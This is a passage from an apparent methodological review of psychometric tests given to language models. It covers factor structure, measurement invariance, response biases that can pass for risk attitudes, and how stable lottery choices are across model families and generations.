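Even 25 models aren't 25 independent cases if some of them share an ancestor. Sühr and colleagues note in a 2026 position paper that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few pretrained ones. Suppose one ancestor learned to answer two unrelated items alike, and developers adapted it into ten models that do the same. A factor analysis would count those ten models as separate evidence that the items measure the same trait.

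Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of such clustering when they estimate an average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between members of the same cluster. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of personality tests in language models, covered 244 models from 49 families, or about five per family. If ρ were 0.5, those models would give the same precision as about 81 independent ones, and if members of a family were identical, as 49. The formula doesn't apply exactly to loadings, but clustering makes them less certain too.

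Models from the same developer can be similar on one measure and far apart on another. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) placed 50 models on one general dimension of questionnaire answers, with scores from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of more than half the range. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro were even further apart, at 5.52 and −7.54. A researcher therefore can't assume that one model from a developer represents the rest.

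A better check is to leave out each family in turn and repeat the analysis. When Contreras did this for 17 developers, at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factors every time. The factors were generally stable, but OpenAI's four models largely determined what the wordiness factor meant. Without them, its congruence, which measures how similar two sets of loadings are, fell to 0.611. A congruence of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.95 or more counts as equivalent.

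### Factor structure in personality studies

The most detailed studies of the structure of models' answers are about personality, not risk attitude. Their difficulties with respondents apply to any questionnaire, but their findings about which items go together may not carry over to risk.

Most of them use the Big Five, which describes personality by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each play 100 personas from short descriptions, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. The personas answered the Big Five Inventory-2, which has 12 items per trait. The table shows the CFI, for which Sühr and colleagues took 0.95 as the lowest acceptable value. The first figure in each pair comes from asking all the items in one conversation, and the second from starting a new conversation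 for each item.

| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three narrower factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4 personas | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. No group reaches 0.95 in any column, and with one factor per trait, GPT-4's personas fit about as badly as people. The difference appears in the middle column, where each trait is split into three narrower factors (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy). But for the language models, Sühr and colleagues required these three factors to be uncorrelated. If a model plays sociable characters as assertive too, the requirement alone will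 worsen the fit, so the middle column probably exaggerates the difference.

The pattern of loadings is stronger evidence. In people, the items for each trait load mainly on their own component, and reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction from the others. None of the three models showed this clean grouping by trait. Only GPT-4 showed any separation of reverse-keyed items, and it was limited.

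Sühr and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is not invariant between people and language models. They didn't run a multi-group analysis because the factor model has to fit each group separately before equal loadings are worth testing, and it didn't fit the language models' responses. Invariance therefore failed at or before the configural level, and they don't estimate how far off a comparison of averages would be.

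Peereboom and colleagues had the same problem when they used repeated runs, rather than personas, as respondents. They gave a 60-item questionnaire on six personality traits to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three OpenAI models, with temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1. The expected factor structure fitted the human data only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75. The analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found no solution for GPT-4. They had to leave out GPT-4 Turbo because its answers to several items never varied between runs.

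Peereboom and colleagues then looked for factors in the data without specifying them in advance. In both remaining models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which share a direction of wording rather than a trait. Fixing the temperature at each of ten values gave no sensible structure either. They infer that the questionnaire doesn't measure the same traits in these models and that the traits may not exist there at all. But we would also expect this result if the runs are repeated tests of one individual, since the covariances would then contain no differences in personality. They acknowledge that their method depends on the assumption that runs are different individuals.

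The loading comparison in the 2026 position paper has the same ambiguity, because it also counts runs as respondents. The full set of loadings for the item about being inventive is:

| Component | People | GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

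In GPT-4 the item is related about as strongly to neuroticism as to open-mindedness, and no loading reaches the usual minimum of 0.3. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the item may measure open-mindedness less well in a language model, or that the model's answers may not follow the five-trait structure. If runs aren't individuals, a third explanation is that the 0.25 isn't a loading on a trait. Sühr and colleagues say they treated the model as a population because the alternative requires a representative sample of models, which nobody has defined.

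Zierahn and colleagues instead treated models as the respondents. They first had the content of five Big Five questionnaires assessed, and found that items adapted for language models could describe the models adequately, while the original human items did not. They then gave the best questionnaire to their 244 models. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 across models. This is better evidence than the earlier studies provide, because the sample is large and doesn't count runs or personas as individuals.

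Plisiecki and colleagues found a similar merging across 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and other subjects. One component explained 47.1% of the differences between their 50 models. This is compatible with the 3%, which is a share of all variation in the scores. The component partly reflected how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and partly how socially desirable its answers are. So a sample of models can show a strong and stable factor that the questionnaires weren't written to measure. If the same happened with DOSPERT, a general factor might reflect how willing models are to say they have a body, which activities like skydiving require.

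Adapting the questions to language models doesn't solve the whole problem. Contreras wrote items about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and found five factors. Their loadings agreed closely between two halves of the data, with a congruence of at least 0.957. But a strict confirmatory model had a CFI of only 0.528, and a looser one that let items load on several factors reached 0.646. Both halves of the data also contained the same 25 models and differed only in the runs, so their agreement shows that the runs were consistent, but not that 25 other models would produce the same five factors.

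### Whether the tests are too strict for simulated people

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject factor analysis and invariance tests as measures of how well a model can simulate people. They call using invariance as an indicator of a model's capability "both trivial and irrelevant". They are interested in using personas in place of human subjects in social experiments, and they set aside whether a model has a personality of its own.

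Bai and colleagues argue that personality questionnaires often fail to reach full invariance between countries, so to pass these tests a simulated population would have to resemble a human one more closely than human populations resemble each other. No current method comes near that, and a test that every model fails can't show which model is better or whether a more detailed persona helps. They compare such tests to a microscope and say the field needs a telescope to see the direction of progress. They instead examine how stable and distinguishable the simulated personalities are, and whether average traits change with the characters' age as they do in human surveys. On these measures, longer and more realistic persona descriptions gave better results.

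Bai and colleagues are right that a bare pass or fail is a poor way to grade role-play. When a program finds no solution, as happened to Peereboom and colleagues with GPT-4, the researcher doesn't learn how far the model was from succeeding. But fit indices can show the kind of gradual improvement Bai and colleagues want to detect. In the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, the CFI for all five traits together rose from 0.36 in GPT-3.5's personas to 0.58 in GPT-4's.

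Despite this objection, invariance tests can still be used to decide whether two scores are comparable. Invariance is necessary even when it is hard to achieve, and comparisons of the age curves depend on it. If simulated 60-year-olds score higher on conscientiousness than real ones, the difference is meaningful only if scalar invariance holds. Comparing only the shapes of the curves still requires metric invariance.

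The objection also doesn't apply to comparisons between two models' risk attitudes, because the models don't need to resemble people. A set of lottery choices could measure risk attitudes in the same way in both models but quite differently in humans. The models' scores would then be comparable with each other, though not with human scores.

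## How response habits can pass for risk attitudes

A model can get a high score on a risk questionnaire simply because it tends to pick high numbers. Psychologists call this a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement.

Two of the most common instruments for measuring risk attitude, DOSPERT and Holt and Laury's price list, have no protection against response habits. A higher rating means more willingness to take risks on all 30 DOSPERT items, and the safe lottery is Option A in every pair of the price list. Suppose a model picks Option A out of habit in 30% of its choices and otherwise goes by expected value. A risk-neutral respondent makes 4 safe choices, but this model will average 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, about as many as a clearly risk-averse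 person. If the researcher swaps the labels so that Option A is the risky lottery, the same model averages only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 safe choices and looks risk-seeking. The average of the two versions is 4.3, which is close to the true value of 4.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, treats the preference for a particular option label as specific to each model, so even models from one family may differ. If the answer that counts towards the score always has the same label, this preference adds a constant to each model's score. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used a gambling task with lettered decks of cards and found a strong preference for certain letters in the first round, before the model had learned anything about the decks. Shuffling the decks reduced the effect of this preference but did not remove it.

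In Mikaelson and colleagues' lottery task, a model answers "accept" or "reject" when offered a sure amount instead of the lottery. A habit of accepting would lower its certainty equivalent and look like risk aversion. The study's reworded prompts vary the phrasing of the probabilities, the layout of the options, the scenario and the tone, but "accept" still means taking the sure amount. Some newer models switch almost exactly at the expected value, which leaves less room for such a habit.

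### Separating the bias from the attitude

Researchers usually expose response bias by including reverse-keyed items. In a risk questionnaire, "I enjoy betting" would be forward-keyed and "I keep away from bets" reverse-keyed. A bold respondent agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while a respondent that agrees with everything agrees with both. In a choice task, switching the risky option from one label to the other exposes a bias toward either label.

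Meyer and colleagues express this as a model of the answer that respondent i gives to item j:

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and the attitude θ_i is in points on the same scale. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The bias b_i is how many points too high the respondent's answers are on every item, with a negative value meaning they are too low. The noise is ε_ij.

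Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items is then R_f = θ_i + b_i, and its mean answer to the reverse-keyed items is R_r = 2m − θ_i + b_i. The bias raises both means, but the attitude raises one and lowers the other. Subtracting the two means therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the attitude:

θ_i = m + (R_f − R_r)/2

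b_i = (R_f + R_r)/2 − m

Take two models that answer a risk questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer to forward-keyed items | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Mean answer to reverse-keyed items | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Attitude: 3 + half the difference | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Bias: half the sum − 3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Models A and B have the same attitude to risk, but A looks bolder on the forward-keyed items, where it scores 4.0 and B scores 3.2. A looks more cautious on the reverse-keyed items, where researchers subtract each answer from 6 before scoring, which gives A 2.4 and B 3.2. A scores 3.6 overall if a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, and it matches B's 3.2 only if half are. Someone could therefore make A look bold or timid by choosing which items to include.

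The same equations show whether attitude or bias accounts for more of the differences within a whole group of respondents. If respondents differ only in attitude, those with a high forward mean have a low reverse mean, and the two means have a negative correlation. If they differ only in bias, both means rise together and the correlation is positive. In general the covariance of the two means is σ_b² − σ_θ², where σ_b² is the variance of the bias between respondents and σ_θ² the variance of the attitude. Each mean has a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², provided that attitude and bias are independent. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the differences that is due to bias:

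σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means bias has no effect, 0 means attitude and bias matter equally, and +1 means the respondents differ only in bias.

This method assumes that a bias affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on short personality tests for people, calls that assumption improbable, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation. It still recommends using both kinds of item, because without them researchers cannot even roughly separate agreement with the content from indiscriminate agreement.

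### Results on personality

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to 56 models and treated each as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model received each item in a separate conversation and had to reply with one of the permitted answers. The study used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five are the Big Five scales of the 300-item personality inventory, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 measure risk preference through questionnaires and choice tasks, and 1,507 people had completed them in an earlier study.

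On neuroticism, the forward and reverse means correlated at −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models. Without the five models that gave one answer to every item, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, between +0.55 and +0.74.

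These percentages are for the Big Five and can't be applied to risk attitude. They are also shares of the differences between models, so 84% doesn't mean that 84% of any one model's answer is bias. If post-training has given most models a similar personality, the trait varies little between them, and even a moderate bias will account for most of the differences.

The absolute size of the bias fell only slightly as models got larger. Among the 46 open models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias was no larger than the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

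### Internal consistency on the risk instruments

Researchers who want to know whether a questionnaire works often check its internal consistency, meaning how strongly the answers to its items go together. The most common measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose average correlation with one another is r, after turning round the reverse-keyed ones, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Both a shared trait and a response bias can make answers to different items correlate. Six items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an alpha of 3.66/4.05, or 0.90, which many researchers would take as evidence that the items measure one trait. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that, in people, a tendency to agree raises the correlations among all the items of a test, so positive correlations become stronger and negative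 ones weaker.

Suppose a group of models all have the same risk attitude, and that half of the variation in each answer comes from bias and half from noise. If they answer four forward-keyed items, any two items correlate at 0.5 and alpha is 2/2.5 = 0.80, even though the models don't differ in attitude. If two of the four items are reverse-keyed, reverse-scoring those answers also reverses the bias in them. Two of the six pairs of items still correlate at 0.5, but the four pairs that mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate at −0.5. The average correlation falls to −0.17 and alpha to −1.33. If the models did differ in attitude, the mixed pairs would tend to correlate positively and alpha could stay high.

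Meyer and colleagues found roughly this pattern. On instruments where all or nearly all of the items were forward-keyed, the average correlation between items across models was 0.61, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was negative, as low as −0.52 on one choice task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with internal consistency at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the one-sided instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones, as one would expect if people differ in the traits and models mostly don't.

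Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions, and the correlation was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all of them. One condition used only risk instruments and had each open model continue from the recorded answers of real people. The restriction to risk instruments matters because personality scales make up much of the balanced end of the main comparison, so the −0.95 alone could reflect a difference between personality and risk. Other conditions showed the model its earlier answers, reversed the order of the options, or used the model's probabilities for each answer instead of its top choice. Splitting the open models at 7.5 billion parameters also made little difference. The effect on risk instruments is therefore unlikely to come from small models or from one style of prompt.

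Meyer and colleagues measured the bias on risk more directly by scoring each instrument twice, once from its forward-keyed items and once from its reverse-keyed ones, and comparing the scores after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. The mean absolute bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality scales. Across both domains, it was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. Even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles on the two sets of items. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the bias is smaller on personality because training data contain more about personality tests than about risk instruments, but they did not test this explanation.

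The average human profile had a bias of only 0.09. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each model's figure is for that model alone, while averaging over many people lets leanings towards high and low answers cancel out.

### Choice tasks

Lottery choices can still be biased, even though the respondent doesn't rate itself. Meyer and colleagues found that choice tasks followed the same pattern as questionnaires and seemed, if anything, more sensitive to bias. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, found that people's scores on behavioural tasks changed considerably more over time than their self-reports did, which makes the tasks a weaker measure in at least that respect.

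The evidence from choice tasks is more limited than the evidence from questionnaires. Only two of the tasks that Meyer and colleagues gave directly to the models varied the label on the risky option. In one, Decisions from Description, the risky option has one label when the gamble is about gains and the other when it is about losses. People often avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose. A model with the same pattern might pick one label throughout the task and appear biased toward that label, even though it was responding to the payoffs. In the other task, Lotteries, the order of the options was random for people but fixed for the models, so the human and model results come from slightly different instruments. Rerunning each gamble with the labels swapped would show whether the models were following the label or the payoffs.

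### Which level of invariance fails

A response bias corresponds to a difference in intercepts. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, a respondent whose attitude is at the midpoint has an expected answer of m + b_i. In the example above, this is 3.8 for model A and 3.0 for model B on every item. The models have the same attitude but different expected answers, so scalar invariance fails and their averages are not comparable.

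An invariance test can detect this failure only if some items are reverse-keyed. If all the items are forward-keyed, A's intercepts are 0.8 higher throughout, and this will appear as a difference in attitude. If some are reverse-keyed, then after reverse-scoring, A's intercepts are 0.8 higher on the forward-keyed items and 0.8 lower on the others, a pattern that no single difference in attitude could produce.

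*Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) shows this with simulated questionnaires. Two groups had the same average level of the trait, but some respondents in one group tended to agree with every item. When all the items were forward-keyed, the scale generally passed the invariance tests at every level, but the groups' estimated averages differed by 0.19 standard deviations when the tendency was weaker and by 0.35 when it was stronger. When half the items were reverse-keyed, a strong tendency made the scale fail from the configural level on, because differences in how readily respondents agreed formed a separate factor. Adding a factor for agreement restored invariance and brought the estimated averages close to their true values.

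Two groups of models could therefore pass an invariance test on DOSPERT and still have response bias. On a balanced scale, a comparison between the 56 models and a human sample would probably fail at the configural level, because response bias varies much more between models than between people.

Research on people has the same problem. In *Clusters of cultures*, van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016) describe two countries whose citizens have equally traditional views of the family but differ in how readily they agree with survey questions. If researchers ignore this difference, one country gets a higher score. *More than just noise* compared attentive respondents with careless ones. Setting the loadings equal across the two groups lowered the CFI by only 0.001, but setting the intercepts equal as well lowered it by 0.020, twice the usual limit. Apparently, the items related to the trait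 in much the same way in both groups, but the careless respondents chose systematically different levels of agreement.

We don't yet know whether the loadings are equal across language models. Meyer and colleagues' equation fixes every loading at +1 or −1, so it assumes metric invariance instead of testing it. Suppose a model has an attitude of 4.0 and no bias, but its answers move only a quarter of a point for each point of attitude. Its means will be 3.25 on forward-keyed items and 2.75 on reverse-keyed ones, and the method will estimate its attitude as 3.25. Meyer and colleagues found that models cluster near the midpoint of the trait scales. The models may be alike, or their answers may only weakly reflect any differences between them.

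### Possible causes of the bias

Some of the 56 models answered too high and others too low, so acquiescence alone does not explain the bias. A general tendency to please the user by agreeing would push all the models the same way. Answering to look good is also a poor explanation. A model that presented itself as calm and agreeable would agree with flattering items and disagree with unflattering ones, and the method would count that pattern as a trait. It would also count it as a trait if post-training had trained a model to sound careful about money.

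Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of the response bias were stable within a model, most of all within a single questionnaire. The bias was less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, so a researcher can't measure it on a personality test and subtract it from a lottery score. Their abstract describes the resulting profiles as artefacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". This is right about the profiles, but a stable bias is itself a property of the model. A model that favours the first option in a test may well favour the first one listed when a user asks it to choose between two investments.

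One known mechanism is repetition of earlier answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had models answer surveys in the role of particular people and found that a model that chose a number such as 4 early in a conversation tended to use it again for items with similar wording. Such repetition can't explain the main results of Meyer and colleagues, who asked each item in a new conversation.

Difficulty with negation is another possible explanation, since "I do not avoid bets" is harder to process than "I enjoy betting". Meyer and colleagues checked this by leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation, and the correlations hardly changed.

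The direction of a bias can also depend on how it is measured. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether that means agreement or disagreement. His baseline was how often a model chose the second option when the question named both, but in the "disagree" wording, "no" corresponds to the first option.

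The two wordings are a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed version of one question, so one can compare them directly. A model with no bias that answers "yes" to 60% of the "agree" questions should answer "yes" to 40% of the "disagree" questions, which makes 50% overall. Adding up Braun's English counts for the two wordings gives the following shares:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" overall |
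|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no bias. Braun's data support his more general finding that wording changes the answers a great deal, but they don't show that models share a habit of saying "no".

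### How far the result reaches for risk attitude

Comparing forward and reverse scores requires instruments with both kinds of item, and only nine of the 24 risk instruments have them. These are the two choice tasks, three impulsiveness scales and four sensation-seeking scales. Impulsiveness and sensation seeking are related to risk attitude but distinct from it. DOSPERT is not one of the nine, so Meyer and colleagues could not measure the bias on it, although a strong bias would produce the high consistency of models' answers on risk questionnaires keyed in one direction. Differences in keying also complicate comparisons between questionnaires. Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, used DOSPERT together with a personality inventory in which 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed. A general shift towards higher numbers would raise a DOSPERT score in full but would partly cancel out in the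 inventory.

The method also misses some habits. A model that answers 3 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5 has forward and reverse means of 3, so its estimated attitude is 3, its estimated bias is zero, and it looks like an unbiased respondent with moderate views. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out a preference for the midpoint, a preference for extreme answers, and differences in how easy items are to agree with. If a scale's forward-keyed items are milder than its reverse-keyed ones, every respondent's estimated bias will be off by the same amount. This error doesn't affect the correlations between the two means, but it could affect the figure of 0.51.

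Meyer and colleagues tested all the models without a persona and at temperature zero. The temperature probably matters little, since the pattern also held when they used the open models' answer probabilities. They ran only the main condition on the proprietary models, and ten models are too few for firm conclusions about that group. They queried these models in April and May 2026, and since bias was lower in the more capable ones, later models may have less of it.

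Many of the items also presuppose a human life. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares giving such tests to language models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number even though the robot has no pulse. If a statement like "I like to go to parties" has no clear application to a model, the model may answer from habit because nothing else determines its answer. Meyer and colleagues accept that better-suited instruments might reveal stable dispositions that theirs did not.

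Some evidence suggests that models differ in more than their answering habits on suitable tasks. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting or concrete each word is. They divided the variation in the ratings into what all the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's own reactions to particular words, and noise. The reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, and a model's reactions on one quality helped predict its reactions on the others. A general preference for high numbers can't produce these differences. But the study measured only word ratings, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict anything about a model's behaviour.

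*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reports that 50 models have diverse and stable risk preferences, and that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it more risk-averse. Stability can't establish that these differences are attitudes, because response biases are stable too. Further training could also change a model's answering habits along with its caution. To count as an attitude, a model's risk aversion would have to persist when the safe option's label and position change.

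## Equal lottery scores from different decision procedures

Several recent models get the same lottery score when the safe option's label and position change. This rules out a habit of choosing by label or position, but it doesn't show that the score reflects an attitude to risk. A model that multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the option with the larger total will look risk-neutral however the lottery is worded, because the arithmetic doesn't change. Another model may get the same score by considering what a bad outcome would mean and deciding that the gamble is still worth it. The two models may choose differently when the payoffs are pensions instead of tokens.

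The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, who gave the same gambles to models of different families, sizes and generations. They did not run a formal invariance test, so any conclusion about invariance is an inference from how the scores vary.

### One gamble in many wordings

The basic task is the token ladder from the first section, in which a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15. The options are labelled A and B; the accept-or-reject wording comes from a separate experiment with dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the order of the options and the response format (multiple choice, free text or JSON, a structured data format). They also varied whether a model saw all eleven sure amounts in one conversation or each in its own.

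Two further sets of variants change the prompt's text. The 37 structural variants mostly keep the information and change its form. For example, they replace "50%" with "5 in 10 times", put the options in a table, or use the tone of a legal contract, a drill sergeant or a film noir. All but one of the 31 semantic variants add a detail that shouldn't sway an agent with a settled preference, such as that a financial adviser will review the answer, that most people choose the certain amount, or that it is a Tuesday.

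The table gives results for four models, in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeats of one prompt. The other rows show the largest gap between certainty equivalents from different versions, leaving out the most variable fifth for the structural and semantic variants. Higher numbers mean less stability in every row.

| What varies | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
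|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Structural variants | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Semantic variants | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presentation | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

The paper's text describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the other three models. This must be a slip, because every row measures variation and Opus 5 has the highest figure in each, which makes it the least stable of the four.

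This instability affects comparisons between models. In a separate run of the token ladder, the certainty equivalents were 9.10 for Opus 5 and 9.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of 0.40. Changing only the presentation moves Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens and doesn't change GPT-5.6 Sol's. If neither model's attitude depends on the presentation, equal intercepts in one presentation imply unequal intercepts in the other. A researcher could therefore make the gap between these two models several times larger, or perhaps reverse it, by choosing a format.

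The zeros for the other models are limited too, because they don't cover the excluded fifth of the variants and every variant describes the outcomes as gains. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven models gave different advice on high-stakes decisions when the same outcomes were described as losses instead. Replacing the fixed templates with conversational paraphrases, which was done for three of the models, hardly changed the average effect of the framing. A model can therefore be stable under rewording and still respond to whether outcomes are described as gains or losses, which shouldn't matter.

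### Newer and larger models

Mikaelson and colleagues tested how stability changed across five generations of OpenAI models, using fifteen models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in up to three sizes. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is risk neutrality on this ladder. Answers also varied less with each generation, with a few exceptions around GPT-5.4 that the researchers don't explain.

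Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in every generation. The smaller models also moved less steadily toward neutrality. The mini model rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to a slightly risk-seeking 10.02 in GPT-4.1, and the nano model fell from 8.97 in GPT-4 to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

The ladder is too coarse to show that two models agree exactly. A model that would accept as few as 9.2 tokens instead of the gamble rejects a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10, and so does a model that would accept no fewer than 9.9. Both score about 9.5. The 95% interval for a model that switches at this step runs from 9.02 to 9.98, so a model that appears perfectly risk neutral could be slightly risk averse.

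### The case for calculation

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are stable because they increasingly decide by calculating expected value. Calculation would move the certainty equivalent to the expected value and make it insensitive to wording, so this hypothesis would explain why models became more risk-neutral and more stable at the same time.

This has some support from older models, which were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together and when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Both conditions make it easier to work out the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

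*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar split among 20 models. It compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the larger expected payoff. Three leading models built for step-by-step reasoning (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) correlated with this agent at 0.86 to 1. Leading conversational models correlated with it at below 0.5, and they reacted strongly to the order of the options, to gain or loss framing, and to requests for an explanation. Open models of the same family fell on different sides of the split depending on whether they had been trained for mathematical reasoning, which Ge and colleagues consider the likely cause. But the study used only three basic pairs of gambles.

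They also made the arithmetic harder by replacing the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Every model then moved away from the expected-value agent. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved little, while the conversational models and the open reasoning models mostly moved a lot. The calculation hypothesis predicts this pattern. However, asking for a mathematical explanation often made choices less consistent with expected value than asking for a single sentence did, which fits the hypothesis less well. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may only produce more words when asked for mathematics.

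Their three reasoning models were also nearly insensitive to gain and loss framing, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed a framing effect in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. This may be because a model calculates when it gets a bare lottery but does something else when a user asks for advice.

### Caution that disappears when a calculation is possible

A low score can also conceal a readiness to calculate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, gave 28 models the St. Petersburg game, a classic puzzle about risk. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each further toss is half as likely to decide the game but pays twice as much, so each adds $1 to the expected value:

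(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The game's expected payoff is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models also named a finite price, and the median was $10.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. At the same temperature, 26 models bid that amount. Since half of the models had offered $10 or less for the original game, at least a dozen must have offered about twice as much for a version that never pays more than the original. No single attitude to risk explains both bids. More plausibly, these models calculate the expected value when it is finite and otherwise rely on something else, perhaps a learned sense of what a reasonable bid looks like.

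Training can lower the bids without changing this pattern. Huang and colleagues compared three open Qwen models with versions Alibaba had further trained to follow instructions. The trained versions bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, but their pattern of responses to changes in the game became more human-like in only 10 of 42. Someone who looked only at the bids could conclude that training had made the models more cautious in a human way.

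### Scenarios and the number-only baseline

Mikaelson and colleagues also put the 50% gamble into 13 vignettes, which are short realistic scenarios. Six concern people, such as a choice of treatment for a disease or of a fund for teachers' pensions. Seven concern an AI system's own situation, such as its computing power or autonomy. The payoffs come in different units, so the study places each certainty equivalent (CE) between the gamble's low payoff L and its high payoff H:

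u = (CE − L) / (H − L)

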